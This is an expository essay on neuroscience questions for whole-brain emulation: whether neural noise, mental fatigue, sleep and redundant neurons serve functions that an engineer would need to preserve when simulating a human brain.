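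Adult birds also use their remaining variability. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard played a burst of noise to Bengalese finches whenever the birds sang a certain syllable above a chosen pitch, or below it in other tests. The birds shifted the pitch to avoid the noise. They could do so only because the syllable already varied slightly, so some attempts did not trigger the noise.

Variability has uses outside learning too. Rusakov and colleagues mention contests in which an animal does better if its opponent can't predict what it will do.

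### Noise as a measure of uncertainty

According to the *sampling hypothesis*, neural activity at any moment represents one possible state of the world, and its variation over time represents uncertainty. Suppose a shape in the fog has a 70 per cent chance of being a dog and a 30 per cent chance of being a fox. The network would spend 70 per cent of its time in a "dog" state and the rest in a "fox" state, and other circuits could use these proportions to decide how cautious to be. If the activity stopped varying, the network would stay in the "dog" state and would no longer represent the uncertainty.

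A version of this idea applies to synapses. Experience never determines the ideal strength of a synapse exactly, and a synapse might signal this uncertainty by how much its responses vary. If synapses follow Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in, those that receive spikes more often should vary less, because they have had more feedback. Less variable synapses should also change less during learning. Recordings from the visual cortex fit both predictions.

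But Malkin and colleagues found in 2024 that saving energy produces the same two patterns. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits while penalising them for reliable synapses. The training did not require the networks to represent uncertainty. The networks made the most important synapses reliable and let the others vary, and the important ones tended to have frequent input and to change slowly. For the same total penalty, these networks were considerably more accurate than networks with equal noise in every synapse, though more noise still lowered accuracy overall.

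The brain may therefore use synaptic noise to estimate probabilities, or it may only appear to because it is saving energy. Malkin and colleagues note that we could tell which by finding out whether other brain areas use the information about uncertainty. Until someone does, we won't know whether removing this noise from an emulation would sharpen the person's judgment or make it overconfident.

### Unreliable release and old memories

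In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) gave each synapse in an artificial network both a strength and a release probability. During training, the release probability rose when the synapse needed a large correction and fell when it did not. Most synapses ended up unreliable, and a few important ones became reliable. These networks extracted more information about handwritten digits per unit of energy than networks whose synapses always worked. When every synapse instead had the same fixed release probability, the network needed more energy than one without failures, so the saving came from learning which synapses could be unreliable.

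The release probabilities could also protect memories. Schug and colleagues made reliable synapses slower to change and trained the network on five pairs of digits, one after another. It remembered the first pair better than an ordinary network. To test how much the release probabilities themselves contributed, they fixed the actual release probability at 50 per cent and used hidden values only to decide which synapses should change slowly. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on this task and by 5.6 on a harder one. Half of all releases still failed at random, so the test doesn't show whether a network without any failures would have done worse.

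An engineer could remove the noise from an emulation by replacing a synapse of strength 1 that works 30 per cent of the time with one of strength 0.3 that always works. The average signal would stay the same, but the software would no longer store the release probability, which, under this model, may mark how important the synapse is. Schug and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rat visual cortex and found some support for this, because synapses with a higher release probability changed less during learning. It would be safer to keep the release probability for use in learning, even if it no longer made the synapse fail.

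### Cells that respond only sometimes

In the fly's mushroom body, many Kenyon cells respond to an odour on some occasions but not others. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* compares 124 of these cells with 285 cells from the part of the mouse cortex that handles smell.

| Response to an odour | Fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| In more than half the trials | 6% of cells | 4% of cells |
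| In some trials, but no more than half | 29% of cells | 43% of cells |

Similar odours tended to activate the same reliable cells but mostly different unreliable ones. The researchers put these responses into a model of how flies learn. After a few trials, the synapses of the reliable cells had changed as much as they could. Those of the unreliable cells kept changing, so after long training the unreliable cells contributed most of the improvement in telling similar odours apart.

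This benefit comes from a model, and nobody has tested it in the animals' behaviour. Simple computer programs identified the odours slightly better with the reliable cells alone than with all the cells. It is also unclear whether the randomness itself helps. Unreliable cells are mostly those whose input is close to their threshold, and they might be just as informative if they gave a weak response every time.

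Random input from the nose doesn't explain the variation well, because in the model it would have to be nearly as large as the signal. The best match came from moderate noise in the inhibitory APL neuron. Noise from many separate inputs tends to cancel out, but a fluctuation in APL affects every cell at once.

### Telling a use from an accident

LMAN is strong evidence that neural variability can be useful. It takes up tissue and energy, and silencing it makes the bird's song less variable without preventing the bird from singing. An animal would be unlikely to maintain such a pathway if variability were only a nuisance. Whether LMAN's irregular firing begins with ion channels or with chaos, the pathway delivers variability where it is needed for learning.

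Limits on space and energy can explain the noise in thin axons and small synapses, so the noise alone isn't evidence that it is useful. Like a conduction delay, it may still have acquired a use. Noise greater than the size of the parts requires would be better evidence of a function. Rusakov and colleagues cite one possible case, a study suggesting that common excitatory synapses have a structure that makes their responses as variable as possible. In their analysis, if thresholds were perfect, this variation would only do harm, so they suspect that it has a role theorists have missed.

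APL's noise is harder to classify. It could be a side effect of using one large neuron for inhibition, or it could be what makes long training worthwhile. Researchers could test this directly in an accurate fly emulation by replacing APL's fluctuations with their average, readjusting the thresholds, and seeing whether the emulated fly could still learn to distinguish very similar odours.

### Running an emulation with less noise

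Removing noise can change what a neuron does even when its average input stays the same. Suppose 40 synapses are active at once, and each raises a neuron's voltage by 0.5 millivolts half the time. The total averages 10 millivolts. A neuron with a threshold of 11 millivolts fires on 32 per cent of occasions, and one with a threshold of 9 fires on 79 per cent. If each synapse instead adds 0.25 millivolts every time, the total is always 10, so the first neuron never fires and the second always does. This could affect much of the cortex, because in many models the average input to a neuron is below its threshold and only fluctuations make it fire.

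Pseudo-random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed, could replace the lost noise. Faisal and Laughlin's simulated channels already used random number generators. Neurons respond to voltages regardless of their origin, so they should not be affected by the numbers being predictable in principle. Predictability could matter in a contest, since an opponent with a copy of the emulation and its seed could work out its next move. Generating a number takes a few simple operations and uses much less energy than reading a synapse from memory.

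The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. Giving each Kenyon cell its own random numbers would not reproduce a fluctuation in APL that reaches all of them together. Shared noise is also the most worth reducing where a signal must be accurate. By Barta and Kostal's formula, the variance of the combined activity of *n* similar neurons whose responses have an average correlation of *r* is about 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they varied independently. For 1,000 neurons, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

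An engineer could therefore lower the noise in some circuits and keep it in others. The best place to start is timing errors in thin axons, then perhaps the pathway from the eye to the cortex, where accurate transmission matters most. Within the cortex, each reduction would require new thresholds. Circuits used to try out movements should probably keep their noise. Without it, an emulated pianist might play a familiar piece more evenly but find it harder to correct a bad habit, because every attempt would be the same.

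## Mental fatigue and sleep: running out, or a signal to switch

Professional chess players start to make uncharacteristic mistakes after four or five hours. RISC's *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue*, a 2026 seminar abstract, notes that a computer can play for as long as it has power. An emulated player would run on a computer but have a copy of a human brain, so whether it tired would depend on what fatigue is. If people tire because something in the brain runs out or builds up, an engineer could correct the amount in the emulation. But fatigue may instead signal that the mind has better things to do, and an emulation without that signal might continue a task when another was more worthwhile.

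### What counts as mental fatigue

*Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* defines mental fatigue as the tiredness or lack of energy that follows prolonged mental exertion. In muscular fatigue, by contrast, the muscle itself works less well and takes longer to recover. *Highlighting the Role of Mental Fatigue as a Health Risk Factor* reports that mentally tired people find physical tasks harder than usual, even though their hearts and metabolism respond normally. Mental fatigue also differs from sleepiness, which grows with time awake even in someone who has done nothing all day, and from boredom, which can set in within minutes and disappear as soon as something interesting happens.

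Mental fatigue is hard to separate from sleepiness, boredom and low motivation in practice. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, the tasks that tired people also tended to increase all three. People also don't always rate harder work as more tiring. *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue* describes a study in which 31 people with brain injuries and 17 healthy people found a trivial letter-recognition task about as tiring as a demanding memory task. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (2026), however, people rated the hard versions of three tasks as more tiring than the easy ones.

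### Does self-control run out?

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect they called *ego depletion*. A later version of the theory identified the resource as glucose in the blood. But the brain's energy use hardly changes with what a person is thinking about, and a general shortage of glucose should impair vision as much as self-control.

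Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest glycogen, a stored form of glucose, as a more plausible resource. Support cells called astrocytes keep a small reserve of it, and the brain may limit its activity to protect this reserve. Their model explains why people work harder for a larger reward, since the reserve has not run out and a larger reward can justify using more of it.

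Early experiments seemed to show a substantial depletion effect. A 2010 meta-analysis put it at *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if depletion had no effect. Large replications across many laboratories found a much smaller effect.

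*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) found almost no difference. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that its task was a poor test of self-control and promised their own replication, as Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* reported. Vohs then led a larger project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), for which specialists in ego depletion helped choose the tasks.

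In 20 of the study's laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. Half of them then followed a more complicated rule on a second page, and everyone went on to tracing puzzles, most of which had no solution. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story, half of them without using the letters "a" or "n", and then everyone answered questions that required careful estimation. The people given the harder first task found it much more effortful and somewhat more tiring, but they did hardly any worse on the second task.

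| Replication | Laboratories | People | Effect (*d*) | Chance that a depleted person does worse than a rested one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |

Only the effect in the bottom row was statistically significant. Vohs and colleagues calculated that their data were 4.4 times as likely with no effect as with an effect of about 0.3. That calculation left out the 30 per cent of participants who failed the project's preset checks. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and the data no longer clearly favoured either possibility.

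A few minutes of self-control therefore seem to leave people almost as capable as before. But the demanding part of the project's tasks lasted only five to eight minutes, so the results are only weak evidence of how a full day's work affects people.

### A day of hard thinking

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, had 40 people do mental tasks for six and a quarter hours. A letter appeared on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, participants said whether it matched an earlier letter, and in another they classified it by a rule that depended on its colour. For the 24 people in the hard group, the earlier letter was three places back and the rule changed 12 times in 24 letters. For the 16 in the easy group, the earlier letter was one place back and the rule changed once.

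After each block of 24 letters, participants chose between an easy, smaller reward and 50 euros that came with a wait, a demanding mental task, a session on an exercise bike or a risk of winning nothing. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing the easy option about half the time.

By the end of the day, the hard group chose the easy option more often when the alternative involved waiting or effort, but not when it involved risk. The easy group's choices did not change significantly. Both groups reported a similar increase in fatigue, so these reports alone would not have revealed the difference.

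The hard group also kept up its accuracy on the tasks, which paid for correct answers. Other studies have found that a larger reward improves performance even in exhausted people. *An experimental study on the effect of symptom expectations on mental fatigue* cites evidence that fatigue makes effort less appealing mainly when the reward is low. These results count against the idea that tired people have no self-control left. They are consistent with tired people saving a reserve, and also with effort having become more unpleasant.

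Wiehler and colleagues think that effort becomes more unpleasant because a by-product builds up, and they propose that it is glutamate. Glutamate is the neurotransmitter at most excitatory synapses, and too much of it outside cells can damage neurons. In brain scans at the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control, but not in the visual cortex. Glutamate and a related molecule, glutamine, had also become more mobile in the hard group's prefrontal cortex. Molecules move more freely outside cells, so more of the glutamate and glutamine may have been there.

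The difference in concentration came mainly from a fall in the easy group rather than a rise in the hard group. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, also points out a problem with the quantities. The groups differed by about 10 per cent, or roughly 1 millimole per litre averaged over the tissue. The space outside cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. That is more than 1,000 times the normal level and about 100 times the level that kills neurons within minutes.

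The scanner must therefore have detected something else, perhaps a change in how cells were processing glutamate for energy. Möller still considers it plausible that hard thinking uses up some metabolic resource. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* (2026) measured glutamate more directly and found no build-up outside cells, but the measurements covered only 20 minutes of a task that may not have been very tiring. The shift in people's choices is better established than the chemical explanation, since the same team had found in an earlier study that people chose more impatiently after hard mental work.

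### Fatigue as the cost of what you are not doing

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental fatigue can arise without anything running out or building up. According to *When do we experience effort?*, they regard the feeling of effort as a measure of *opportunity cost*, the value of what the same mental processes could be doing instead. *Feeling the force* notes that people can always daydream instead if a task leaves them enough attention. A hard task leaves less, so it should feel more effortful. People also tend to expect less benefit from continuing a task as they gain experience of it, so the alternatives become increasingly attractive.

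This explains why money helps tired people, since a larger reward makes the current task worth continuing. It also fits the finding in *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* (Robison, 2025) that challenging goals can prevent fatigue. But it is harder to reconcile with the day-long experiment, in which the hard group became less willing to do mental or physical work that would take place after the experiment, when the letter tasks would be over. The opportunity cost of that later work should have been the same for both groups, unless hard work had made the hard group's evening plans more attractive.

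Wiehler and colleagues also object that if fatigue exists to free people for more rewarding activities, it is odd that people with burnout or depression are too tired to enjoy them. A defender of this idea could answer that a useful signal can malfunction, as pain can when it becomes chronic.

Both explanations could be true. A brain could take into account the value of other activities and also the growing metabolic burden of the current one. An experiment that gave people identical work and varied only the appeal of the alternatives would help show how much each factor contributes to fatigue.

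### Sleep-like activity in a tired cortex

In deep sleep, large groups of cortical neurons fall silent together and then fire together, about one to four times a second. These *slow waves* can also appear in small areas of a waking brain. They may explain some effects of fatigue even if the brain is not short of fuel.

In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier ego depletion tasks had been too short, so they had people work for about 45 minutes on tasks that either did or did not require self-control. In recordings from 44 people, slow waves over the frontal cortex increased more in the self-control group.

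Participants then played a game in which each player chooses between sharing peacefully and trying to seize everything. Of those who had not needed self-control, 86 per cent chose peace, compared with 41 per cent of those who had. In a second study with 403 people, the self-control group was also more aggressive. Yet the two groups reported similar fatigue and sleepiness, and they did equally well on a test of holding back a response. People with a larger increase in slow waves were more likely to choose aggression, but the experiment can't show whether the waves caused it.

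Slow waves also accompany lapses of attention in people who have not been working hard. The Nautilus article *Adults with ADHD experience sleep-like brain waves while awake* describes a 2026 study in which 32 adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had more of these waves than a comparison group. The waves were associated with more errors and slower reactions.

An emulation could have slow waves even if it did not reproduce the brain's metabolism. *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* notes that slow waves arise in slices of cortex and in cultured cells, so networks of cortical neurons seem to generate them on their own. In *Spatially structured heterogeneity shapes large-scale cortical dynamics* (2026), a computer model of the human cortex produced local slow waves at an intermediate setting for *adaptation*, the tendency of neurons to become less responsive after firing. An engineer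 could probably suppress the waves by lowering that setting, but if the waves do for a small area what sleep does for the whole brain, that area would lose the benefit.

### Relieving fatigue in an emulation

If fatigue comes from a falling reserve of glycogen, an emulation that models the reserve could keep it full. If it comes from a by-product building up, the software could reset the by-product to its morning level every few minutes. Unlike restoring a rested copy, either change would keep the day's memories. But if the software stored the by-product's level and left out its removal, someone whose brain was scanned after a hard day might never stop being tired.

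Glutamate itself would be a risky target because neurons use it to send signals and to make other molecules. The reset should therefore apply only to any excess outside the cells. In *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025), people with moderate glutamate levels in one frontal area made the most mental effort.

Opportunity cost requires a different approach because there is no stock to refill. Suppose successive hours on a task are worth 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 units, and the best alternative is always worth 5 units an hour. Over six hours, a person who switches after three gets 24 + 15 = 39 units. Someone who never feels like stopping gets 30 and would carry on after the task had become worthless.

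An emulation's operator could start a second copy to do the alternative task, so the first copy would no longer give up anything worth 5 by continuing. If an hour of computing costs 1 unit for each copy, the first copy should continue until an hour of its work is worth less than 1, which means working for five hours instead of three. A fatigue signal inherited from a life with only one body would make it stop two hours too early. The best setting for the signal would be lower than the copied one, but above zero.

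Copying changes the opportunity cost only when it doesn't matter which copy does the other activity. A second copy can answer the first one's mail, but if it has dinner with a friend, the first copy has still missed the dinner. Copying also doesn't increase the capacity of a single mind, where remembering three letters still interferes with daydreaming.

The fatigue signal may also be hard to remove without affecting other abilities. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used brain stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex before people decided whether to do a memory task for a reward. According to their model of these decisions, people then tired less as their efforts accumulated, but the prospect of effort put them off more. The area seems to help people take on demanding work as well as to make them tire of it,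 so an engineer who turned it down to reduce fatigue might also make people less willing to take on that work.

### What an emulation might still need sleep for

Sleep probably has several functions. An inactive animal uses less energy, and sleep may clear substances that build up during the day. Wiehler and colleagues cite evidence that glutamate falls during sleep, along with slow-wave activity. An emulation that runs on ample electricity and doesn't model the build-up of waste would not need sleep for either purpose. But sleep also strengthens memories, and it may reset synapses. Bostrom and colleagues declined to recommend less sleep with these other functions in mind.

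According to the *synaptic homeostasis hypothesis*, which Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed more than two decades ago, learning during the day makes synapses stronger overall, and sleep weakens them again. An emulation that learned by the same rules and never slept could become unstable. In the earlier example, each spike led to 0.8 further spikes. If each day's learning raised that number by a net 1 per cent and inhibition didn't adjust, it would pass 1, the threshold for runaway activity, after 23 days.

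Engineers could prevent this by multiplying every synapse by the same fraction each night, but that might not do everything sleep does. If a useful synapse grows from 1 to 1.6 during the day and an irrelevant one from 1 to 1.2, scaling both down until they again total 2 gives 1.14 and 0.86, so the useful one is still only a third stronger. If sleep instead left the useful synapse at 1.6 and cut the other to 0.4, the useful one would be four times as strong. Some evidence suggests that sleep is selective in this way. Among mice that had learned to run on a complex wheel, those whose synapses not involved in the task weakened more during sleep also improved more.

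Tononi and Cirelli's laboratory has produced some effects of sleep in waking mice. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, kept mice awake for five hours. For the last 30 minutes, they used light to repeatedly silence neurons in a patch of cortex on one side of the brain, in the rhythm of deep sleep. The mice had genetic changes that made certain neurons respond to light.

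When the mice later slept, the treated patch had weaker slow waves than the matching patch on the other side, as if it had already had some sleep. The researchers killed other mice before they could sleep and found fewer AMPA receptors at synapses on the treated side, a sign that excitatory synapses there had weakened.

The researchers also tested memory. Mice explored a floor with one texture, and then one group slept freely while two others stayed awake for an hour. In one of the groups that stayed awake, light imposed the sleep rhythm on both sides of the brain during that hour. A day later, half of the floor had a new texture. Mice that remember the old texture spend more time on the new one. The mice that had received the rhythm did as well as those that had slept, and both groups did better than the mice that had stayed awake without it.

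In six mice, the researchers lowered the firing rate by about as much as before but held it down steadily, without the alternating rhythm. This had no significant effect on later slow waves. Six mice are too few to rule out a small effect, but in five others that received both treatments, the alternating rhythm worked better than the steady reduction every time. Firing less would save energy, but it evidently wasn't enough to reduce the need for sleep.

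The experiment separates memory and synaptic weakening from being asleep, but not from waste clearance. The rhythm might also clear waste, which the researchers did not measure. Slow waves are also an incomplete measure of sleep need. They reflect synaptic strength, so they could look normal in a brain that still needed sleep for another reason. Synaptic weakening may itself save energy, as smaller synaptic currents did in the food-restricted mice.

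Outside researchers raised further questions in *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026). Luis de Lecea said it was unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex, and Adrien Peyrache said nobody knew whether treating one area could reduce the whole brain's need for sleep. The rhythm also imitates only deep, non-dreaming sleep, so the experiment does not show what dreaming sleep contributes.

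Researchers could run a cleaner test with three copies of an accurate emulation. They could keep the first awake while holding its waste products at morning levels, rescale all of the second's synapses by a single factor each night instead of letting it sleep, and let the third sleep normally. If the first copy's memory failed and the third's did not, waste buildup could not be the whole reason memory fails without sleep. Comparing the second and third would show whether uniform scaling can replace sleep.

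If an emulation does need the rhythm of deep sleep, one region at a time could go through it. In NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep’s restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* (2026), Cirelli compares this to dolphins, which sleep with one half of the brain while the other stays alert. It would be simpler to let the whole emulation sleep and run it faster. At ten times normal speed, an eight-hour night would take 48 minutes, and sleep would still serve all its functions, including any that nobody has identified. Running faster than the outside world would matter much less during sleep than when the emulation is awake.

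## Redundancy as insurance against injury

People can lose many neurons before anyone notices. This may be because brains evolved spares in case of injury. An emulation's operator can restore it from a backup, so an engineer might delete the spares to save computation, but this would be safe only if the spares had no other function.

### Spare parts, alternative parts and shared work

Redundancy is the duplication of parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives the example of a boat with two identical engines, which can get home on one. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, meaning that different parts can do the same job. The distinction matters because an empty fuel tank stops both engines but not the oars. *Degeneracy* cites the heart's pacemaker cells as an example of redundancy in the body, since many identical cells set the beat. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001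 that degeneracy is common throughout biology.

*Graceful degradation* is a gradual decline in performance as parts fail. A hall with 100 light bulbs gets slightly dimmer when one burns out. None of the bulbs was a spare, because each contributed to the light.

### How much loss brains tolerate

In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley taught rats to run a maze, damaged their cortex and tested whether they remembered it. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes one experiment with 19 rats, in which he injured between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that small lesions had brief effects or none. Larger lesions caused memory loss in proportion to the amount of damage, regardless, within wide limits, of where the damage was.

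A rat with a complete spare copy of a memory should lose nothing until damage reaches both copies. Lashley's results look more like a gradual loss as the damage increased. He thought that the cells involved in a habit might be widely scattered, or that no cells might be specialised for it at all. Later work favours scattered cells, since *The Emergent Engram* describes methods for tagging the cells that were active when an animal learned something.

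Parkinson's disease kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region that supplies dopamine to areas controlling movement. Reviews often state that half of these neurons are gone when the first movement symptoms appear. Grosch, Winkler and Kohl (2016), in *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons*, estimate about 30 per cent, based on studies that worked back from the losses at death. *Lasting Impact* gives 48 per cent, and reports a loss of 33 per cent in healthy people as they age. The estimates may differ partly because some researchers count the losses of normal ageing and others do not. When symptoms begin, the dopamine supply has fallen further than the number of neurons, by 68 to 82 per cent in one region.

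These neurons may be spare only for walking. According to *Levodopa treatment*, high dopamine levels might mainly benefit other functions, such as emotional learning, which a movement test would miss. *Parkinson's Disease* notes that some movement problems appear years before the classic symptoms.

The speed of the damage also matters. *Neuroplasticity* reports that people with slow-growing brain tumours have fewer obvious deficits than people with fast-growing tumours or strokes. During an operation, surgeons can briefly disable a spot in the brain with an electric current to test whether the patient needs it. Some spots that were essential at a first operation were no longer essential at a second. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a case in which the area controlling movement shifted backwards across a major fold of the cortex as a tumour grew.

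A duplicate ready to take over would also help after a stroke. Much of the brain's tolerance therefore seems to come from other areas gradually learning the lost function, although strokes and tumours differ in more than speed. Young brains can reorganise extensively. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* mentions a man who had his left hemisphere removed at age 5 and had above-average language ability at 26. An emulation that kept learning could reorganise too, provided it still had neurons to reassign.

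### One rhythm from many settings

Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit of neurons that drives stomach muscles in a repeating three-part rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six variants of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which made 20,250,000 circuits. They then used 15 features, such as the length of each burst of spikes, to compare the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

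Of these circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) were within the normal range on every feature. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers had tried, from zero to the maximum, as long as the other settings suited it. The seventh nearly always had to be weak. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation between real animals in many of the circuit's parameters. Crabs with different settings all cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but extreme changes make the rhythm break down and expose the differences between animals.

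This is degeneracy across a population. Each crab has only its own combination, so it cannot use the others as a backup. The results also don't mean that an engineer could safely change one setting of a working circuit, since almost 98 per cent of the combinations failed.

### Small lesions that do great harm

A stroke about a centimetre across can paralyse one side of the body if it hits the bundle of axons that carries commands from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. Blocking a fly's two APL neurons makes it hard for the fly to tell similar odours apart. If spare neurons evolved as insurance, they don't protect some of the parts an animal most needs. A second bundle of long axons might take up too much space, but that explanation is less convincing for the fly, which would need only one more pair of neurons.

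### The case for insurance

The psychologist Robert Glassman defended the insurance hypothesis in 1987. Medler and Dawson (1994) recount in *Training redundant artificial neural networks* that he used reliability theory, the mathematics engineers use to predict failures, to estimate that the brain is at least twice as large as short-term survival requires. He also cited a review of 279 adults who had developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, as infants. They functioned normally, though some had less than half the usual amount of brain tissue. But their brains had developed with the condition, so these cases are a poor guide to how much tissue an adult brain could lose without impairment.

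Critics object that our ancestors rarely survived brain damage, so natural selection had little opportunity to favour spare neurons. Ordinary wear is a better candidate than head injury for explaining the redundancy. If a task needs 100 working neurons and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a lifetime, the chance that exactly 100 neurons all last is about 1 in 38,000. With 120 neurons, the chance that at least 100 last is about 99 per cent.

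A margin of a fifth is much smaller than Glassman's factor of two. Some types of neuron would need a larger margin, such as the dopamine neurons, which healthy people lose at 5 to 10 per cent a decade. If a third of them die over a lifetime, the brain has to start with 50 per cent more than it will eventually need. Gradual loss can therefore justify some spare neurons, but doubling the whole brain would be worthwhile only if large injuries were frequent or the extra neurons had another benefit.

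### What else extra neurons can do

Extra neurons can make a noisy signal more accurate. If *N* neurons have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √*N*. In 1983, the neurobiologist William Calvin applied this to throwing. He calculated that hitting a target twice as far away requires timing eight times as precise, and so 64 times as many neurons. The table uses a typical timing error of 10 milliseconds for a single neuron.

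| Neurons averaged | Timing error (milliseconds) | Error after half of them die |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Someone who lost half of these neurons could still throw, and a doctor might find nothing wrong. But the timing error would grow by 41 per cent, and the person would miss distant targets more often. Shared noise limits how much adding neurons can reduce the error. If the neurons' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the timing error could not fall below 1 millisecond, however many neurons took part.

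Rachel Wilson and Hokto Kazama found a possible case of averaging in the sense of smell. According to Harvard Medical School, many pairs of neurons carry nearly the same signal about an odour, and both signals reach cells that may compare them. A faint signal that arrives on several inputs at once is more likely to come from an odour than from electrical noise.

A larger population can also store more. In the simple memory network described earlier, 1,000 units on each side can store about 7,000 pairs of patterns, while 500 can store only about 2,100. If the larger network had stored 2,000 pairs so far, half of its units might look unnecessary, but without them it would have almost no room for new pairs.

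Medler and Dawson tested whether redundancy helps learning. They made five copies of a small artificial network's working layers and added units that combined the copies' answers. When the task was to decide whether the number of active inputs was odd or even, the enlarged network learned much faster and always succeeded, whereas the original sometimes failed. The enlarged network also guided a simulated robot arm more accurately. However, five copies require five times as much computation in each round of training. When the researchers adjusted for this, the original network was ahead early on and fell behind only with longer training. The enlarged network also had more adjustable connections, so duplication itself may not explain the improvement.

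Finally, redundancy may arise without serving a purpose. Medler and Dawson cite a 1976 calculation that if neurons connect at random, two neurons joined by one route will inevitably be joined by others.

If spare neurons existed purely as insurance, performance should stay level until they ran out, whereas if neurons share the work, each loss should do a little harm. Lashley's results support shared work. The late appearance of symptoms in Parkinson's disease seems to support insurance, but this evidence is weaker if subtle problems begin years earlier.

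### How surviving neurons can compensate at once

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, show how tolerance of injury could follow from the way neurons share work. In their model, other brain areas read a signal *x* by adding up the neurons' firing rates, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The result is an estimate, *x̂*. The network settles on the firing rates that minimise

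*E* = (*x* − *x̂*)² + *βC*,

where *C* is the cost of firing and *β* is how heavily that cost counts.

Suppose two neurons, each with a weight of 1, represent a signal of 300. If *C* is the sum of the squared firing rates, it is smallest when the neurons share the work equally, so each fires 150 times a second. Each neuron also inhibits the other. When one dies, the survivor loses that inhibition but still receives the same excitation, so it speeds up to 300 spikes a second. This keeps the estimate at 300 without any change to the synapses.

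Compensation fails when no combination of the remaining neurons can represent the signal. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary. If neither neuron in the example could exceed 200 spikes a second, the remaining one would represent signals up to 200 perfectly but fail on stronger ones. In a simulated network of 32 neurons, random losses of 70 to 80 per cent did little harm when firing rates were unlimited. With a maximum of 80 spikes a second, the network tolerated losses of only 40 to 50 per cent. It failed after smaller losses when the researchers removed neurons with similar roles together, as a local injury might.

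Some circuits have no spare neurons. Crickets and cockroaches sense wind direction with a few neurons that each cover a different range of directions. When researchers killed one of these neurons in cockroaches, the others didn't change their firing, as the model predicts for a circuit without overlap. In cats, after researchers used a drug to silence small patches of visual cortex, other neurons began to respond more to the edges that the silenced neurons had responded to most. This also fits the model, but the drug acted slowly enough that synapses might have changed, and Barrett and colleagues say that the model has not yet been strictly tested.

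In the model, the same adjustment happens in a healthy brain whenever a stimulus silences some of the neurons. This adjustment could therefore have evolved because it makes signals accurate and efficient, even if no animal had ever injured its brain.

### Trimming an emulation

With backups, a digital brain would not need any neurons that serve only as insurance. Simulated neurons don't die unless the software makes them, and memory chips can correct their own errors. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to repair any single wrong bit. Building a reliable system from unreliable neurons takes far more duplication. Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that the mathematician John von Neumann was unhappy with his own solution because it needed far too many neurons, and they had to be better than real ones.

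Trimming could greatly reduce computation. Deleting a random half of the neurons would delete about three-quarters of the synapses between them, since a synapse remains only if both of its neurons do. If the remaining neurons fired at the same rates as before, the number of synapse reads would fall by three-quarters. If they compensated by firing twice as often, it would fall by only half, and the brain would lose some of the sparse firing that keeps memories distinct.

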